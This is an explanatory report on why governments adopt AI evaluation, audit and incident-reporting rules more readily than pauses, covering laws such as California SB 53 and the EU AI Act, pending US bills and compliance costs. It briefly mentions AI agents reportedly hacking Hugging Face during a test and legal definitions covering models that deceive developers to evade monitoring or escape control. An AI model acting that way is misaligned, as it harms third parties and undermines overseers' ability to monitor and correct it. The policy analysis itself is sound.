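# Why AI evaluation and monitoring rules are adopted more readily than proposals to pause AI development

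## What separates an evaluation or monitoring rule from a pause?

Governments worried about advanced artificial intelligence can ask to see what developers are doing or tell them to stop. Since 2023, they have taken many measures of the first kind. The United Kingdom and the United States have set up public bodies that test AI systems, the European Union and several American states require developers to assess severe risks and report accidents, and Illinois will require outside audits. As far as the public record shows, no national government has adopted a general pause on AI development.

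In the American states, too, the heaviest bills failed to gain traction while more modest ones became law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American, European and industry frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS. Support for slowing AI development extends beyond campaigners. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed a slower pace, but President Trump dismissed their calls, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

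### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and its maker is a frontier developer. Lawmakers need something they can measure, so they mostly define the term by the computing power used in training. California's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, and its AI Office can add individual models below that. CSIS noted that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above California's threshold and about fifteen between the two thresholds.

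A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it could help cause serious harm. An evaluator might ask a model for help growing a dangerous pathogen and compare its answers with an expert's. The American bills in the CSIS comparison all cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. An evaluation produces information, and a separate rule has to specify what anyone must do with it.

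A monitoring rule lets outsiders follow what the developer does, through published plans, incident reports or inspections. In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether the developer's safety controls exist and work. A developer that fully followed its own plan could pass its audit even if its model's evaluation results were alarming.

### A ladder of rules

The possible rules can be ordered by how much control each takes from the developer over whether to build or release a model.

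| Rule | What it means | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer tests the model, or lets others test it, if it wishes | The model comes out |
| Published safety plan | The developer must tell the public how it handles severe risks | The model comes out |
| Incident reports | The developer must tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong | The model stays in use |
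| Mandatory audit | An outside body must check the developer's safety controls | The model comes out |
| Mandatory pre-release access | The developer must give the model to a government or outside tester before release | The model comes out after the testing period |
| Power to suspend | Officials may order a developer to halt work or withdraw a model | The model comes out |
| Licensing | Nobody may build or release a model without government permission | The model stays in the laboratory |
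| Pause | Nobody may develop systems above some level for a time | Training waits until the pause ends |
| Ban | A prohibition with no end date, on a kind of system or on a use | The system or use stays illegal |

The largest step in strictness is from a power to suspend to licensing. If a government is slow, short of staff or unpersuaded, a model can be released under a power to suspend or any weaker rule, but is held back under licensing or any stricter one.

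### One model on every rung

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. Shortly before release, the company's tests suggest that the model could give a beginner expert-level help with a biological weapon.

Under voluntary testing, the company may keep this to itself or give access to the model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department office that examines frontier models. Five developers had agreements with the center by mid-2026, according to CSIS. Under a voluntary agreement, the center's staff can tell the company what they found but have no power to delay the release.

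Where the law requires a published safety plan, the company must already have explained how it decides that a capability is dangerous and what safeguards follow. By release day it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, though it may redact trade secrets and security details. California leaves the plan's content largely to the developer. An earlier version of the bill prescribed no particular standards, according to the California Assembly's analysis. But the law requires a large developer to follow the plan it wrote. If that plan contains a conditional pause, a commitment to stop if a stated test result or event occurs, then continuing after that result or event would seem to break the law. The company could still rewrite the plan, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

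Incident reporting starts later, and in California the worrying test result would not trigger it. Critical safety incidents there include a loss of control that injures someone and, outside testing, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The company must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and, if lives are in imminent danger, must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Deadlines in the EU's code of practice range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to a person's health, rights or property.

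From 2028, the Illinois law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the act and their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor gets unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. An audit could reveal that an alarming result never reached the people who approved a model's release, but because audits are annual, the model may have been on sale for months by then.

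Mandatory pre-release access would delay the company, which would have to hand over its model and wait while others tested it. Requiring the testers' approval before release would be a further step, though politicians often blur the two. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, then described something close to licensing, a process that would allow the release of such models "after they've been proven safe". The order the White House issued in June set up only voluntary access.

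A power to suspend lets officials overrule a company, but they must initiate the action. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 93*, allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may open talks first, and if the developer offers safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A bill before the US House would let the commerce secretary suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a phrase that a company's lawyers could dispute at length. Another House bill would only require developers to maintain a means of shutting their systems down, which is a much lighter duty than having to shut them down.

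Licensing moves the burden to the company, which would have to apply before releasing a model, or before training it if the licence also covers training. Officials could block the model by leaving the application unanswered. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, so the idea has not always come from the industry's critics.

A pause applies earlier in development than an evaluation or monitoring rule. It prevents a company from starting a training run, or forces it to stop one already under way, regardless of its test results. It covers every developer above the threshold, however careful, until a set date or until lawmakers decide that some condition holds.

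Unlike a pause, a permanent ban has no end, so its definition matters more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September 2026 for a permanent ban on "superintelligence", which they define partly as systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Before training starts, a company can estimate how much computing power it will use but can't be sure how its model will compare with people. Officials enforcing such a ban would need capability evaluations to know where it applied.

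The order of the ladder is approximate. A government that takes a year to complete compulsory tests has in effect paused that model, and a licensing office that refuses every application has imposed a ban. Evaluation and monitoring rules still differ in kind from a pause, because they require a developer to show something about a particular model or about its own conduct, while a pause stops the work whatever the developer can show.

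### Two meanings of "moratorium"

People in this debate use "moratorium" to mean either a halt to AI development, which restrains companies, or a freeze on state AI laws, which restrains legislatures and leaves companies freer. In 2025 the US Congress discussed and then dropped a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Lawyers call this preemption, which means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

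In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, while leaving them free to regulate how people use those systems. It would also require published safety plans and an audit every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A legislator could therefore vote for both a "moratorium" on state regulation and an audit requirement without favouring a pause in development. Using "preemption" for limits on state regulation and "pause" for a halt in development avoids this confusion.

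### The least-coercion hypothesis

Political scientists ranked policy instruments by how coercive they are long before anyone proposed to regulate frontier models. In 1974 the Canadian scholars Bruce Doern and Seymour Wilson argued that politicians respond to almost any issue by "moving successively from the least coercive governing instruments to the most coercive", as quoted in a Government of Canada study (1982). In their account, politicians begin with an inquiry, a new office or a statement of intent, then spend money, and turn to heavier redistribution and to regulation backed by sanctions only towards the end. Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!* lists a scale that Doern and Richard Phidd later used, which runs from self-regulation through exhortation, spending and regulation to public ownership.

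*Patterns of Policy Instrument Choice* (Howlett and Ramesh, 1993) lays out the two assumptions behind this reasoning. Any instrument can in principle achieve any aim, and governments in liberal democracies prefer the least coercive one available. Governments move to more coercive instruments slowly, if at all, when the regulated group resists or the public keeps up its pressure.

For AI, the hypothesis predicts voluntary testing and new expert bodies first, then disclosure, then audits and powers to intervene, and a pause late or never. Britain fits this sequence well. Its government preferred guidance and voluntary measures in 2022 and set up an institute to monitor AI risks in 2023. The party that took power in 2024 promised binding rules but had not passed them by mid-2025 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). The American bills of 2026 also fit, at least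 as proposals. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face. After a summer of alarm, senators were discussing whether government auditors should test companies' products themselves (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

Other evidence fits poorly with the idea that governments start with mild measures and move to stricter ones. California's legislators first passed a bill with shutdown obligations, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then a successor that the California Assembly's analysts called "very light-touch". California started with a mild measure if only enacted laws count, but its legislators voted for the stricter one first. In June 2026, the month of its voluntary testing order, the US government also used export controls to block non-citizens from two Anthropic models. The controls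 were much milder than a pause on development, but the government had gentler options.

Decades ago, Howlett and Ramesh objected that governments often use coercive instruments from the outset, to look tough, and that nobody had a reliable way to rank instruments by coercion. According to the Canadian study, Doern and Wilson never explained why politicians move to more coercive instruments. In *Governance and Coercion*, Sager (2009) found that strong networks of public and private actors led to more restrictive alcohol control rules across the Swiss cantons, where much of the literature expected softer ones. On that evidence, close cooperation between AI companies and government testers need not keep the rules light.

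The assumption that supporters of a pause have most reason to reject is that policy instruments are interchangeable. If training the system is itself dangerous, reporting on it cannot substitute for stopping it, and a government that chooses reporting has chosen a different aim as well as a less restrictive tool.

A government that adopted a pause without first trying lighter rules would count against the hypothesis, as would one that kept to the lightest measures through years of rising pressure. Pressure must be measured separately, such as through polls or serious incidents, because inferring it from the adoption of stricter rules would make the hypothesis impossible to disprove. Even if governments did move steadily from lighter to stricter rules, that order would not show why. Officials may start with lighter rules because they dislike coercing companies, or because companies do not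 fight those rules.

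## Which proposals have been adopted, and which have stalled?

Between March 2023 and December 2026, governments adopted a range of evaluation and monitoring rules but, as far as the public record shows, no general pause on AI development. However, the US Congress has not passed any of the binding evaluation bills before it. Adoption gets rarer as rules get stricter, so evaluation rules and pauses do not divide neatly into adopted and stalled proposals.

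The table gives the date each measure was published, signed or vetoed. For pending bills, it gives the date they were introduced. "Binding" means that the measure imposes a legal duty, or would if it became law.

| Date | Place | Measure | Rung | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | International | Open letter for a six-month pause | Pause | No | No general pause followed |
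| July 2023 | China | Rules for public generative AI services | Close to licensing | Yes | In force since August 2023 |
| Oct 2023 | United States | Executive Order 14110 | Reports to government | Yes | Revoked January 2025 |
| Nov 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute, now AI Security Institute | Voluntary testing | No | Operating |
| Nov 2023 | United States | AI Safety Institute, now CAISSI | Voluntary testing | No | Operating without a permanent head |
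| May 2024 | International | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Published safety plan | No | 20 companies signed |
| June 2024 | European Union | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Incident reports; power to suspend | Yes | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| Sept 2024 | California | SB 1047 | Mandatory audit, plus shutdown duties | Would have been | Vetoed |
| Feb 2025 | California | SB 813 | Voluntary outside certification | No | Not enacted in 2025; 2026 outcome unconfirmed |
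| Feb 2025 | California | AB 1405 | Rules for auditors | Would be, on auditors | Not enacted in 2025; 2026 outcome unconfirmed |
| July 2025 | European Union | Code of Practice | Safety plan; outside evaluation | No | In use |
| Sept 2025 | California | SB 53 | Published safety plan; incident reports | Yes | Law |
| Sept 2025 | US Congress | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Mandatory pre-release access | Would be | In committee at last report (June 2026) |
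| Oct 2025 | International | Statement on Superintelligence | Ban, with conditions for lifting it | No | No national ban followed |
| Dec 2025 | New York | RAISE Act | Published safety plan; incident reports | Yes | Law |
| June 2026 | United States | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary pre-release access | No | Testing framework still unpublished in October |
| 2026 | Illinois | SB 315 | Mandatory audit | Yes | Law; audits start in 2028 |
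| July 2026 | US Congress | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Mandatory audit; power to suspend | Would be | Revised, not passed |
| July 2026 | US Congress | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Power to suspend | Would be | In committee |
| Sept 2026 | US Congress | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Pause, licensing and ban | Would be | In committee |
| Sept 2026 | United States | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary audit | No | Auditors due by 31 December |
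| Dec 2026 | US Congress | MONITOR Act | Licensing | Would be | Introduced |
| Dec 2026 | US Congress | SAFE AI Act | Mandatory pre-release access; power to block release | Would be | Discussion draft |

China adopted strict rules early. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could sway public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering those services to the Chinese public. In practice, companies wait for approval, which is close to licensing. The rules mostly concern political content, though, and they apply to public release, not to training. They show that a government can begin with strict rules when it wants to control a product's output, but they are weak evidence of its willingness to stop development.

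### The European duties

The EU's AI Act sets two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As CSIS summarises them, developers of such models trained with more than 10²³ calculations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ calculations, where the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", developers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

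The Act describes each duty only in broad terms. The detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing the code is optional, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that refuse, as Meta did, must still comply and show the AI Office in some other way that they do.

Outside evaluation was one of the more sharply disputed parts of the code. The Act lets developers evaluate their own models, but the code calls for an outside evaluator unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitably qualified experts. CSIS reports that companies thought the code went beyond the Act even with these exemptions, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, insisted that companies should not "grade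 their own homework". The exemption for a shortage of experts could apply widely while so few organisations can test frontier models.

EU member governments were reluctant to put any duties on frontier developers, according to CSIS, and even the strictest members of the European Parliament never considered requiring a shutdown mechanism like the one in California's SB 1047.

### Illinois and the argument over audits

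Like the laws in California and New York, Illinois SB 315 requires a safety plan, risk assessment and incident reports. It is stricter because it also requires an annual audit. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar requirement for outside evaluation, but legislators removed it because of fierce opposition. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

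These deletions are better evidence for the ladder than any count of bills, because the same legislators were dealing with the same companies over a single bill, and the safety plan survived but the outside check was removed. Illinois has nevertheless made audits compulsory. A bill in Michigan would do the same, but CSIS judged in mid-2026 that it was not close to final approval and might lose the provision before then.

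No developer has yet had to undergo an audit under the Illinois law. The first outside audits may well be voluntary. Six companies that signed the White House accord agreed in early December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That is a year before the Illinois duty begins, but missing the deadline would not break any law.

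Two California bills addressed the more basic question of who would do the auditing and why anyone should trust them. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first drafted it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defence in court if someone later sued them over harm that their model caused. Critics could reasonably worry that certifiers competing for customers would be too lenient.

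AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and meet standards of independence and conduct, but it would not have required any AI company to hire one. Neither bill became law in 2025. Their fate in 2026 is unconfirmed, so they count here as neither successes nor failures. Even as proposals, they show how much of the groundwork for AI audits is still missing, since a legislature can easily order an audit but somebody has to build the profession that carries it out.

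### From open letter to bill

The best-known call for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk, but no general pause followed, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

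The signatories also wanted independent experts to audit shared safety protocols, and governments to create AI regulators, track powerful systems and large stocks of computing power, and support a system of auditing and certification. Governments have since adopted some of these measures, including the EU's AI Office and Illinois's audits. The signatories had requested a pause in the same document, but three years later no government had adopted one. This comparison is a little unfair to the pause, because they wanted a six-month delay in 2023, whereas governments can create a regulator later.

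In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for the work and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement doesn't fit neatly on the ladder because it sets conditions for ending the prohibition but no end date. A government that fully agreed with the statement would still have had to write the law, because it named no computing threshold and no body to enforce the prohibition.

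Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

The bill combines three kinds of proposal, starting with a pause. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules.

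Under the American bill, a company could apparently keep selling a model it had already released but, on a literal reading, could not retrain it, even to fix a flaw. The bill uses the same threshold as the EU, so by Epoch AI's count it would have covered about eighteen models in May 2026. In Europe, developers must evaluate those models and report to the AI Office, while the bill would require them to stop work on the models.

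The pause would last until the department had hired its staff and finished its rules, and agencies are often late with both. Depending on their view of AI, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or end it sooner by rushing out minimal rules.

Licensing would follow, with developers required to submit plans before starting development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The third element is the permanent ban on superintelligence, which also covers systems with "precursor" characteristics. These include the ability to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Whether the ban covered models already on sale would depend on how much deception or help was enough to qualify. The sponsors narrowed their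 main definition before introducing the bill. Their advance summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, also covered systems that only match human performance, whereas the definition in the House bill refers to surpassing it across most fields.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could be barred from the AI industry for ten years. The sponsors' summary compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and also lists a "corporate death penalty".

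Neither version has become law. The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on even less sweeping rules. Some likely allies also held back. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

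### Evaluation bills that have stalled

Congress has not enacted an evaluation rule, which suggests that such rules do not pass easily everywhere. Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September 2025. The bill would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold reported by Congress Docket. Developers would have to take part before deploying such a system. Fines would start at $1 million for each day of violation, according to the bill tracker LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. In June 2026, the tracker still listed the bill in the Commerce Committee, which had received it on the day it was introduced. The same committee now has the Sanders bill.

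The AI Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. It would require developers to keep a means of shutting their systems down and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face breach prompted the bill, which its sponsors introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. But the bill might not have applied to that breach, which began in a test that used an unreleased model, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others.

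*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by mid-September kill-switch, safety and superintelligence bills were all under discussion in the Senate, with no timetable for a vote on any of them. Stricter bills followed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three frontier AI bills they considered serious contenders in early December, none of which has passed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create full licensing, requiring approval before a model's release. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the commerce secretary block a model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

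The SAFE draft would let the government's testing center require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. An official could use that power to slow development a great deal without announcing a pause. The draft is therefore an evaluation bill that includes something close to a pause, and anyone counting the two kinds of proposal would have to decide how to classify it.

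None of these bills has reached a vote, but sponsorship gives a rough guide to support. The ban bill's two lead sponsors are both on the American left, while the kill-switch bill, Hawley's bill and the original FRONTIER Act all had backers from both parties. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that when Representative Lori Trahan strengthened the FRONTIER Act in November, her Republican co-author did not sign on to the changes. This pattern is consistent with support shrinking as rules get stricter. The SAFE draft is an exception, because Hashim and colleagues rated it the strongest of the three December bills and it was the only one with a Republican sponsor.

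### What the count cannot show

Governments have clearly adopted more evaluation and monitoring rules than pauses. It is much harder to establish whether a given evaluation or monitoring proposal is more likely to be adopted than a given pause proposal.

The adoption records of the two kinds of proposal are hard to compare, mainly because the proposals were made in different places. Evaluation and monitoring rules succeeded in American states, in the EU and through executive action. The most detailed pause bill went to Congress, which has not passed a binding frontier AI rule of either kind. None of the six state bills in the CSIS comparison would have paused development. A fair comparison would need a pause bill and an audit bill before the same state legislature in the same year, and there is no clear American example so far.

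Pause bills are also few and new. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, concerns data centers and would restrain AI development only indirectly. By early December, the Sanders and Casar bill had been pending for ten weeks, with an election in the middle, so the lack of a vote is almost no evidence about its prospects. Hawley's evaluation bill had been pending for fourteen months, and the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

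The bill's sponsors did not seem to expect it to pass quickly. They presented it as a top priority for Democrats if the party won back Congress in November, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Sponsors can use a bill like this to show voters and colleagues where they stand and to give the next Congress a text to start from, so much of its purpose does not depend on the present Congress passing it. The same is true of some evaluation bills, whose sponsors also had an election to consider.

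Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. One new member, William Lawrence of Michigan, called for a pause on AI development during his campaign, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety laws but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Every bill pending in Congress lapses when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so supporters of audits and of a pause will both have to introduce new bills.

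A passage rate for each kind of proposal would depend almost entirely on which bills were counted. Legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI-related bills by July 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), but that total includes bills on subjects far from frontier safety, such as deepfakes and hiring software. Sponsors' goals would also affect the rates. A sponsor who wants a law this year will write a modest bill, while one who wants to shift the debate may write a drastic one, so drastic bills would fail more often even if legislators had no particular dislike of pauses.

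Finally, an adopted measure may be weaker or stronger in practice than its legal form suggests. The US testing center, now called CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The center dismissed one director within days of hiring him and lost the next after a few months, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its safety reports. CSIS cites a tracker that graded companies on how well they kept the Seoul commitments, and only Anthropic scored above a C.

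The White House's voluntary testing framework may be stronger in practice than its voluntary status suggests. Officials finished it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, had called it a "de facto" licensing system. In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's licensing regime would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. If these assessments are right, the United States has reached one of the highest rungs of the ladder without Congress passing a law. The table above lists the framework as voluntary because it classifies measures by legal form.

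## What would each kind of rule cost the companies?

A new rule can impose compliance costs and delay costs on an AI company. Compliance costs are what the company spends to meet the rule, including staff, tests, audits and paperwork. Delay costs are the income and competitive position it loses while the rule makes it wait. Most evaluation and monitoring rules impose compliance costs, while nearly all the cost of a pause comes from delay. For the largest developers, compliance costs millions of dollars and a pause would cost billions, although a slow enough evaluation can cost as much as a pause.

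The yearly cost of an evaluation rule is roughly:

**Evaluation cost = F + (c × n) + (d × m)**

F is the fixed cost, such as running a compliance office. Testing and documenting one model costs c, and the company releases n models that year. The rule delays those releases by d days in total, and a new model adds m in income per day. If the company can release its models on schedule, d is zero and it pays only compliance costs.

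For a pause, the sum is:

**Pause cost = G + K + R**

G is the growth in income that the company forgoes, K is the cost of idle computing capacity, and R is the position it loses to rivals not bound by the pause. Adding all three at full value would overstate the loss because they overlap. The idle chips would have helped produce the missing growth, and some of the missing customers will have gone to rivals.

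### Estimates of compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the EU rules for a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations would cost about €644,000 for internal evaluation, €410,000 for external evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total, about €1.4 million, was 0.07 percent of the estimated investment of almost €2 billion in the model. For a model trained with a hundredth as many calculations, compliance would cost about €820,000, or 1.34 percent of the investment.

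The group based these figures on San Francisco salaries, interviews with experts, costs in other regulated industries and the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment. It priced the European Parliament's proposal, the strictest text then under negotiation, so the estimate predates the final Act. The group also wanted stricter rules, so it had reason to show that they were cheap. Its percentages look especially small because the investment includes the full price of the hardware, which a company can reuse for later models. Hardware accounts for about 97 percent of the total for the largest model. But even if five models shared that hardware, compliance would cost less than half a percent of the investment in each.

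Outside audits cost a similar amount. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives estimates, "with very high uncertainty", for four levels of scrutiny. At the lightest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system, rely heavily on what the company tells them and charge perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. An audit lasting several months and based mainly on direct evidence might cost $1 million or more. The two highest levels, with continuous access and specialised technical checks, could cost several million dollars a year, but the paper describes one as very difficult today and the other as infeasible.

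The US Bureau of Industry and Security announced a proposed reporting rule under President Biden in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The bureau expected quarterly reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for all the companies covered, which might number as many as 15. Rinehart (2025) calculates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that this comes to 333 hours per company. Even if lawyers did all the work at $101 an hour, the rate California's official economists use, each company would spend about $34,000 a year.

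Industry groups called this far too low, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports instead. The head of a crypto-payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Official estimates of this kind have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditors that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. But the dispute matters little for a frontier developer, because even if the bureau's figure were ten times too low, correcting it would add only about $300,000 a year.

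Cost estimates are much larger for rules that cover far more companies. California's official assessment of its new privacy rules put the first-year cost of risk assessments at about $207 million, because the rules could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses. The cost per business was under $7,000. Opponents of AI regulation can therefore accurately quote costs in the billions, but those totals are little help in estimating the cost of a law that covers a handful of developers.

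A new rule also adds less than its full cost, because the companies already do some of what it requires. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a study by Oxford researchers, found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the code's safety and security measures. A passage does not prove that a company follows the practice, and a legal duty removes the freedom to drop it later, but these companies would not be starting from nothing. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage judged even the most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies.

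Compliance may also get cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will increasingly run evaluations, compile transparency reports and file them. But AI systems cannot shorten a waiting period fixed by law, such as a six-month bar on distributing a model. As AI improves, the cost of evaluation rules could therefore fall while the cost of a pause keeps rising with the income companies would forgo.

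### A worked example

Suppose a developer earns $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. The annual figure was roughly Anthropic's run rate (its recent income scaled up to a full year) in late May 2026, according to R&D World. If a new model would add 10 percent to the developer's income, each day of delay would cost about $12.9 million. A 30-day delay would cost about $386 million, and a 90-day delay about $1.16 billion.

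The 10 percent is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Income the new model adds | 30-day delay | 90-day delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $193 million | $579 million | $1.18 billion |
| 10% | $386 million | $1.16 billion | $2.35 billion |
| 25% | $966 million | $2.90 billion | $5.88 billion |
| 50% | $1.93 billion | $5.79 billion | $11.75 billion |

Now suppose a six-month pause prevents the company's annual run rate from doubling steadily to $94 billion. The run rate would have averaged $23.5 billion above its starting level, so over half a year the company forgoes half that amount, or $11.75 billion. This is about thirty times the cost of the 30-day delay and thousands of times a €1.4 million compliance bill.

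To double in six months, income must grow by about 41 percent a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $11.6 billion to a reported $16.8 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. If the example started from the third-quarter figure, the 30-day delay would cost about $550 million and the pause $16.8 billion. But Understanding AI says demand for the company's products may be nearing saturation. If income would otherwise have grown by only half in six months, from the original $47 billion, the pause would cost about $5.9 billion.

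The example also assumes that a pause stops all growth, which probably overstates the company's loss. During a pause on development, the company would still take in $23.5 billion over the six months from existing products, and it could find new customers for the models it already had. If such customers accounted for half its expected growth, the loss would again be about $5.9 billion.

But the loss continues after the pause ends. If the run rate then climbs along the same path, six months late, and levels off at $94 billion, the company loses $23.5 billion in total. It would lose more if the market kept growing and it never made up the lost time.

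These figures are all revenue, and lost profit could be much smaller. R&D World reported that Anthropic expected an operating profit of about $559 million on second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, a margin of around 5 percent. The profit lost to a delay depends on how much spending the company can avoid while it waits, which is very little if it has already committed to pay for its chips and data centers.

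Multiplying days by daily income also assumes that the company will launch the model whatever happens. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) instead treats a blocked launch as an option that the company can use later or abandon if the market worsens. In that model, a longer delay never reduces the loss. But if the company would have launched immediately, the simple method overstates the loss because it ignores the value of being able to change plans.

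### Idle chips and rivals

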